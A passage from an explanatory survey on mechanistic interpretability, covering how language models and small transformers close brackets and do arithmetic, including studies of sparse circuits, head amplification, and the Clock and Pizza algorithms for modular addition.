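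There is also evidence that knowing the causal mechanism behind a model's answers improves prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They first used interventions to find the internal values that carry the key comparisons. For a new input, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, they copied these values into runs on familiar inputs and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had for the new input. If it did, the model was probably using its usual mechanism, and the answer was more likely to be correct. Across five tasks, this method improved average prediction scores by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, and methods based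 on causal features had their clearest advantage on out-of-distribution inputs.

The two findings are compatible, because Huang and colleagues predict single answers from one model, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each model in a population follows. Li and colleagues' correlational approach needed hundreds of networks with known behaviour to establish what a hierarchical head predicts, and they acknowledge that assembling such a population may not be possible for real-world models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that AI agents with tools for reading a language model's activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

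Even a successful prediction of this kind shows only which rule a network follows, not the steps it takes. If a sign-matching head predicts the nested rule but works against it, the head would be a poor guide to how the network produces its output.

### Choosing the rule through the training data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task to see whether they could choose which rule the networks learned by changing the training data. They aimed to steer the networks with examples on which the two rules agree, so they could not add strings like "())(".

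Their method relies on a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Then, as ε approaches zero,

λ = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]

If many weights can change with little effect on the loss, halving ε removes relatively little of the volume and λ is small. For two solutions A and B with equal loss on n training examples, Bayesian theory gives odds in favour of A of roughly n^(λ_B − λ_A), ignoring slower-growing terms. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.1 in λ gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 for the solution with the lower λ. The claim that ordinary training follows these odds is only a hypothesis.

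The researchers took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change λ. They compared the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution scores with the three lowest. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". More of them should raise λ for nested networks and so favour the equal-count rule.
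- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two, and their depth is below zero at least as much as above it, as in "))()". More of them should favour the nested rule.

Both rules reject all of these strings. To make the first new training set, the researchers removed 36,600 of the original 100,000 negative examples and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They then trained 100 three-layer networks on each set:

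| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

When the training data included more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. Adding almost equal strings shifted the networks only partly in the other direction. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to rarity, because adding rare examples has a larger effect. About 500 of every 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with 3,700 that are almost equal.

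When the researchers measured λ on the new data, only the results for the almost nested strings matched the theory. Adding more of these strings raised λ for nested networks and barely changed it for equal-count ones. The almost equal strings should have raised λ for equal-count networks, but they lowered it for all networks, and most for the nested ones. This still favoured the nested rule, but not for the reason the researchers intended. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. They also report no comparison with equally large changes chosen without using λ. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training data can determine which rule a network learns than that this theory is the best way to find the right data.

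### Simplified models can diverge too

A similar problem arises when researchers simplify a trained network to make it easier to understand. One common method uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the network's activations vary most, then discards the rest. An explanation of the simplified network may not apply to the original, even if the two give nearly the same answers.

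Friedman and colleagues tested this on transformers, including the bracket models from the previous section. In some cases, the simplified versions matched the originals closely on in-distribution strings but less closely on tests of systematic generalisation. The original sometimes generalised where the simplified version failed, but in other cases the simplified version did better, as with the deeply nested strings mentioned earlier.

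Such gaps could arise because the simplification is derived only from familiar data. A direction that hardly varies on strings up to depth ten may look unnecessary, even if it helps the network distinguish depth eleven from depth twelve. An explanation based on the simplified version would then be accurate for the training distribution but wrong about what the network does beyond it. Matching outputs on familiar strings therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, just as it doesn't establish which rule a model follows.

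### The wrong rule can still be readable

Near-perfect accuracy in these experiments doesn't show which rule a network follows, so it doesn't tell a researcher which mechanism to expect. The mechanism may still be easy to read. For example, the hand-built counting network is easier to describe without its flags for negative depth. A trained equal-count network might be just as simple, although neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and Murfet worked out the steps of one. A researcher who searched it for a check on nesting would find none, and could mistake a readable network that follows an unexpected rule for an unreadable one.

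The first-symbol networks would be harder to describe, because they need one explanation for familiar strings and another for unfamiliar ones. A short, faithful and correct explanation of their behaviour on the training distribution could still omit the fact that the first bracket decides the answer on strings outside it.

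## How do language models close brackets and add numbers?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single formal task from data made for that task. A language model learns to close brackets while learning to predict text and code, and the same weights also process variable names, comments and prose. It might still have a compact mechanism for brackets, or it might combine many partial cues that together usually produce the right answer.

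Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models came out between 2019 and 2023, so their error rates are no guide to current systems. Each prompt is a comment followed by an unfinished line of Python, such as "print(str(str(819", which needs three closing parentheses. All seven models have single tokens for ")", "))", ")))" and "))))", so a model has to choose among four tokens in one step. Their accuracy depended on how many parentheses were needed:

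| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-2 XL is the largest of the four GPT-2 models and the only one that never gets three parentheses right.

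### Many components, few of them reliable

Rai and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each head or neuron raises or lowers each token's score. This technique multiplies the component's output by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it raised the right token's score at least as much as it raised the other three, and looked for components that were correct at least 70 per cent of the time.

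In CodeLlama, 27 of the 1,024 attention heads reached this level for one of the four tokens, six for two tokens and one for all four. Of its 131,072 feed-forward neurons, 852 reached it for one token, six for two and none for more. Reliability on a single token is weak evidence of counting, because a component that always favours ")))" is correct on every prompt that needs three parentheses and wrong on all the others.

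A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so it can only raise one group of tokens when the activation is positive and an opposite group when it is negative. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average activation of −1.04 when the prompt needs one closing parenthesis, which raises ")". When the prompt needs four, the average is 1.29, which raises "))))" but also ")))". Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. They found no components that raised a token only when it was the right one. The model chooses a token by adding up many contributions, most of which also raise wrong tokens.

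The main exception is a head in layer 30 of CodeLlama. It is correct almost 100 per cent of the time for all four tokens, while the whole model averages 96 per cent. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. In these prompts that is the outermost call, so even the best head does not attend to the top of the stack.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

If the errors occur because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, amplifying the reliable ones should correct them. Suppose the reliable heads together contribute 2 points in favour of "))))" over ")))", and all other components contribute 3 points in favour of ")))". The model outputs ")))". Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.6 raises their contribution to 3.2 points, so the model outputs "))))" instead.

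Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by how many of the four tokens they handled reliably, then by how well they promoted the right token without promoting others. They then multiplied the output of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying five heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three parentheses from zero to 100 per cent, and amplifying ten raised its accuracy on four to about 100 per cent. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 per cent on all four tokens, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Amplifying neurons instead of heads did little to improve the smaller models' accuracy.

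So most of these models contained enough information to give the right answer even where they always failed. But the prompts make it hard to tell what the heads track. All the numbers have three digits and no parenthesis closes before the end, so the length of the prompt alone determines the answer, and a head could succeed without following the nesting. The researchers also warn that their synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. On HumanEval, a general test of programming, amplifying 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent and changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one point. This shows that the intervention does little general harm, but not that the heads follow nesting in ordinary code.

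The useful heads are also redundant. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy on closing four parentheses to about 100 per cent. Amplifying some of the heads that matter can also reduce accuracy. GPT-2 Medium reached about 100 per cent with ten amplified heads, but fell to 4 per cent when the researchers also amplified five heads that activation patching had identified at earlier positions in the prompt. Those five heads pass information to later layers, which may not process a stronger signal correctly.

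All seven models close one or two parentheses almost perfectly, but the researchers found no evidence that they use a single procedure. This counts against inferring one simple mechanism from success. A short description may still exist, because the researchers examined only what each component adds directly to the final scores. They did not trace how the reliable heads obtain the count, and their approach could miss components that suppress noise from others.

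### Training a model to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the mechanism easier to find by changing how the model learns. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many places.

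The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they fixed every part of the model outside a candidate circuit at its average activation, and searched for the smallest circuit that still achieved a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Removing only that circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

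One task asks whether a Python list needs one closing square bracket or two, depending on whether it is a flat list or a list inside another list. The circuit for this has three steps:

1. **Detect.** The embedding of an opening bracket, the vector that the model assigns to that token, writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 adds these channels into a single value, which is high at opening brackets.
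2. **Average.** The head gives nearly equal attention to all tokens so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the context. It writes this average to one channel, which the researchers interpret as the nesting depth.
3. **Threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses the average to set its attention scores. It also has an attention sink, a fixed extra term that absorbs attention when the other scores are low. If we treat the ordinary tokens as one with score s, and the sink has score b, the tokens receive a share e^s / (e^s + e^b) of the attention. With s five points below b, the share is under 1 per cent, and with s five points above, it is over 99 per cent. The head therefore produces a strong output only when the average is high enough, and this output favours two closing brackets.

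Redwood's bracket classifier also counts by averaging, but it compares opening with closing brackets. The mechanism Gao and colleagues describe doesn't use closing brackets, so its second step measures how common opening brackets are in the context. That matches the nesting depth only when the prompts resemble those in the task.

### Diluting the average

The circuit makes a prediction that nobody would get from the model's accuracy. An average shrinks as the context grows, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. Suppose that the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.1:

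| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | one | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | two | two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 32 | 0.063 | one | two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 20 | 0.150 | two | one |

Both kinds of error occurred. The full model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors varied with the strength of the channel that holds the average. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made it close a flat list with two brackets. The hand-built network of Yao and colleagues avoids dilution because layer normalisation removes the factor of 1/n from its depth signal, but the circuit, as described, has no such step.

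This is a stronger test than checking that the circuit gives the right answers on familiar lists, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find it. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists. They may average over the context too, but the failure alone doesn't show this, since other mechanisms could also get worse as the context grows.

The three-step description simplifies even the sparse model. The six channels it describes have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward neurons, with another 1,217 connections. The researchers argue that some of these parts are redundant. For instance, a later attention layer seems mainly to amplify the average. When they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal, plus a constant, the model's loss on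 ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Amplification therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the layer's effect.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the swapping test that Redwood used. In early experiments, replacing the activations of the supposedly irrelevant parts with those from random inputs was much harder to get right than fixing them at their averages.

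### What the sparse circuits imply for ordinary models

At the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

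The nesting circuit shows that an interpretable mechanism can also exist in a model trained on code in general instead of on bracket strings. The example is imperfect because the mechanism fails on long lists, so it doesn't fully solve the task. The circuit is much weaker evidence that such mechanisms are typical, because these models had an unusual constraint that made readable circuits more likely. The researchers also chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of work.

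The researchers measured the circuits in terms of each network's own neurons and channels. A dense model could carry out an equally simple computation in directions that span many neurons, and its circuit would then look large only because of the units used to describe it. The 16-fold difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that such simple computations are atypical.

To test whether sparse and dense models work alike, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, small maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. The training also required the combined model to work when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the rest. They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark sharply increased the dense model's probability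 of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These two experiments suggest that the dense model contains usable counterparts of some of the sparse model's features. They don't show that the dense model connects these counterparts in the same way, and neither experiment involved brackets. Some correspondence is also to be expected, because the sparse model learned to imitate the dense one.

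Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix W of an existing model by the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. For an input vector h,

hW ≈ hAB = Σ zᵢBᵢ, where zᵢ = hAᵢ

Here Aᵢ is a column of A and Bᵢ is a row of B. Each term in the sum is a unit that reads from a few input dimensions, produces one number zᵢ, and writes to a few output dimensions. Researchers can remove a unit by fixing zᵢ at its average, without changing the other terms.

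Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using features that are mostly inactive, and with another method that decomposes weights. Their method matched the accuracy of these replacements with less than 1 per cent of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections to have the same effect on a task. They applied it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once, after training the non-zero values further.

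This supports the idea that ordinary models can have more compact circuits than their neurons suggest. It is more direct evidence about typical models than the sparse models provide, because the original models had no special training. But the tasks, which included completing a sentence with the right name or pronoun, did not include closing brackets, and a circuit with few connections may still be hard to understand.

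### Addition as a collection of rules

As with brackets, a language model might do arithmetic by following one procedure or by combining many partial rules. Rai and colleagues applied their method to arithmetic and again found components that promoted wrong answers along with right ones. Amplifying 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition only from 82.3 to 84.3 per cent.

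Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic down to single neurons in four models, studying Llama 3 8B in the most detail. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, are enough for the model to calculate correctly.

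Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or lies within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 120 to 160. All three raise the score of 158, but only two raise the score of 168. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

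The researchers assigned 91 per cent of the top neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still answered many of those prompts correctly, which fits the idea that other rules also support the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers disabled neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt than when they disabled the same number from rules that didn't apply.

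The whole circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness depends on the ratio between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any token, not on the percentage of sums the circuit gets right. For example, if the ratio is 1 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 0.98 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. A ratio below 1 means that a wrong token has the highest score, so a circuit can have high faithfulness even if the correct answer scores slightly below a wrong one on some sums.

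The rules also predict errors poorly. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed prompts. So although a person can interpret most of the neurons individually, this does not yet provide a short description that predicts which calculations will fail.

### Addition as rotation

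Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a single procedure instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number *a* by its positions on several circles and a line, which together form a generalised helix. The circles have periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the number lies at the angle 2π*a*/*T* on each.

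Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. For 27 + 48 on the circle with period 10, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn and 48 is at eight tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with period 100, the same sum ends at three quarters of a turn, which puts the result near 75. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so it gives the approximate sum, while the circle with period 10, where they are 36 degrees apart, gives the last digit. All four periods divide 100, so 75 and 175 have the same position on every circle and differ only in their position on the line.

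A network can add angles by multiplying and subtracting the coordinates of the two numbers:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 create the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers trained to add with wrap-around.

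To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with one number altered, then replaced the altered number's vector with a helix fitted for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's actual vector and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses for addition. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent other properties of numbers too.

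The evidence for the rotation itself is less direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the sum closely fits the activations at the last position in all three models, and took this as compelling evidence that the models all use the Clock algorithm. But the helix shows how the models represent the sum, not how they calculate it, and a collection of rules could also produce such a helix.

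### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements*, a 2025 paper on LLaMA-3-8B, divides earlier research into work that finds algorithms and work that finds heuristics. These findings differ partly in how they are described. For example, a neuron might be active only when cos(2π(s − 5)/10) is above 0.9, where s is the sum. The cosine is 1 when s ends in 5, and at most 0.81 otherwise. One researcher could describe this neuron as responding to a position on the circle with period 10, and another as following the rule "the result ends in 5". Similarly, a neuron that responds to a position on the circle with period 100 would look like a rule about a range of results.

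Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features play a part in how models do arithmetic, but think they explain only some of it. Their account covers all four basic operations, while the Clock algorithm covers only addition. About 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation. For addition, the disagreement is whether the neurons work together as one procedure or contribute as independent rules. Accuracy doesn't settle this, because GPT-J gets 80.5 per cent of the two-number sums right and Pythia 77.2 per cent, and the errors could come from gaps in a set of rules or from a noisy rotation.

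More recent work finds elements of both accounts in the same few neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. It does this rather than move six steps around a circle of twelve, even though it represents months on a circle.

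The researchers showed this by copying activations between prompts. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activations from the August question made it complete an ordinary sum with 14. Across all the questions about months, this second test produced the predicted number more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Such answers make sense if the model relies on circles whose periods all divide 100, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each of those circles. Even when the model named the wrong month, the copied activations often contained the right sum, so some of its errors arise when it converts the sum to a month.

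The addition takes place largely in 28 neurons of one feed-forward layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. The model uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form separate groups, each of which calculates the sum on a circle with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Like Nikankin and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found a small set of specialised neurons. But the groups are more orderly than a set of unrelated rules, and closer to the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

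The circle of months is another readable structure that could have misled researchers. It is present where the prompt names the month, but at the last position it reappears only several layers after the model has done the addition. The number circles are also an incomplete explanation. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times their normal strength to control the model's answers through them, which suggests that later layers also use other information. The result also comes from a single model. Similar number representations in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama are some evidence that ordinary training tends to produce them, but three models are too few to establish that it usually leads to the same way of adding.

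## Do models trained on other formal tasks converge on one mechanism?

Researchers found numbers arranged on circles in small transformers trained on modular addition before they found them in language models. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Several research groups have examined nearly identical networks trained on this task and disagree about whether the networks share one mechanism.

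### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

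The trained network adds angles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed that language models do. It places each number a on several circles, at the angle 2πka/p on the circle with frequency k, where p is the modulus. The attention and feed-forward layers together compute the sine and cosine of the summed angle. The output layer then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

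and adds up these scores over the circles. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score on every circle. With modulus 5 there are only two different frequencies, and the scores for 3 + 4 are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
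| Score for k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On the first circle alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score only 0.69 below the right one. These two score lowest on the second circle, so every wrong answer's total score is 2.5 below the right one's.

The network with modulus 113 uses five of the 56 possible frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the matching formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent without changing the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

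Nanda and colleagues also tracked this mechanism during training. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised. A network that memorises its training pairs fits them as well as one that uses rotations, so the need to fit the data didn't determine which method the networks learned.

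### Adding by averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave this rotation method its name, the Clock algorithm. They trained similar transformers with modulus 59 and found a second method, which they call the Pizza algorithm, in networks whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. Such a network takes the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. With w = 2πk/p, the average is the point

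cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second bracket gives the midpoint's direction, which is half the angle of the sum. The size of the factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on a − b because the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two points are further apart. When the factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from the direction in the bracket.

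The feed-forward layer can double the angle and remove this ambiguity of sign by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The final score is then close to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. Three pairs that all add up to 2 with modulus 5 show the effect on the correct answer's score:

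| Pair | Clock, either circle | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

With an even modulus, the factor can be zero. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so a Pizza network needs another circle to tell them apart.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by restricting a network with uniform attention to one circle at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the restricted network's outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network's overall accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. A network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent accuracy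 with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

To see what favours each algorithm, the researchers mixed ordinary attention with uniform attention in varying proportions. Models with a larger share of ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock rather than the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched to the Clock. The researchers explain this by the operations each algorithm needs. The Clock multiplies a quantity that depends on one input number by a quantity that depends on the other, which attention can do because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input. The Pizza needs absolute values, which the feed-forward layer can easily produce. Extra width makes the feed-forward layer more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

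Perhaps neither algorithm is the usual result. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34 per cent had clearly circular embeddings. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to future work to analyse. Their test for circularity is strict, because each of the four main directions in the embeddings must almost exactly match a single cosine wave. A network that mixed two waves in one direction could fail the test and still add by rotation. Without closer analysis, these networks are not evidence for or against readable mechanisms.

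### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers with overlapping authorship argue that the differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all these networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and 7 and 13 have no common divisor above 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

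A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks use approximate cosets instead of exact ones. Each neuron has a frequency that arranges the numbers on a circle, and it responds to numbers that are close together there, even if they are far apart in counting order. Each frequency therefore rules out some answers, and only the correct answer is consistent with all of them. They call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

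They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough at modulus 113 for a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score, and 13 are enough at a modulus of one million. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

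This account unifies the networks by leaving out some of their steps. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. They acknowledge that quite different Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the features their algorithm uses.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't occur naturally in these networks. They examined the inputs to the first feed-forward layer. For a single frequency, each neuron there receives approximately

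cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, all the inputs depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza algorithm's average, multiplied by two. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs keep the two numbers' positions separate.

Networks with ordinary attention also had nearly equal shifts. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in a group of neurons with the same frequency. Across hundreds of networks, the input pairs that most strongly activated the neurons were distributed similarly in the two kinds of transformer. The statistical distance between the distributions was about 0.03, compared with 0.29 between two designs without attention.

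The same paper gives evidence that the two kinds of transformer still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured whether a network's output responds the same way to small changes in either number's embedding. It should in a Pizza network, which only adds the embeddings, but not in a Clock network, which multiplies them. On this measure, the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, and the largest distance between any two designs was 1.35. The measure could not classify every network correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, and they conclude that attention does a little of the multiplication there.

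Their result is therefore strong evidence against the view that attention alone adds the angles, but it contradicts less of Nanda and colleagues' account. Nanda and colleagues said that attention and the feed-forward layer together compute the sine and cosine of the sum, and they read these values from the neurons' outputs, after the feed-forward layer's non-linear step. A network can feed Pizza-like sums into those neurons and still have the summed angle in their outputs.

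*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Why training favours waves

None of this shows that the task requires waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that does modular addition perfectly even though its weights mix many frequencies. The paper then proves that, for a simple class of networks, a preference for large margins rules out such solutions.

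The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score, measured on the input where this gap is smallest. Multiplying all the weights by ten would enlarge the gap without improving the solution, so the comparison is between networks with the same total weight size. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and no attention, whose neurons square their input. If a neuron has a weight u_a for each possible first number, v_b for each second number and w_c for each answer, it contributes

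(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the score of answer c. The modulus p must be an odd prime, the training data must contain all p² pairs, and the network must have at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The measure of weight size is also unusual: it takes the length of each neuron's weight vector, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

Under these conditions, if a network has the largest possible margin, then u, v and w in each active neuron are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the shifts of u and v add up to the shift of w. Together, the neurons in each such network use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

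Cosines suit this network because squaring their sum produces the term 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The first part contains the sum that the task asks for, and neurons with different shifts can cancel the rest. The proof explains why a neuron should use only one frequency. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ_j û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

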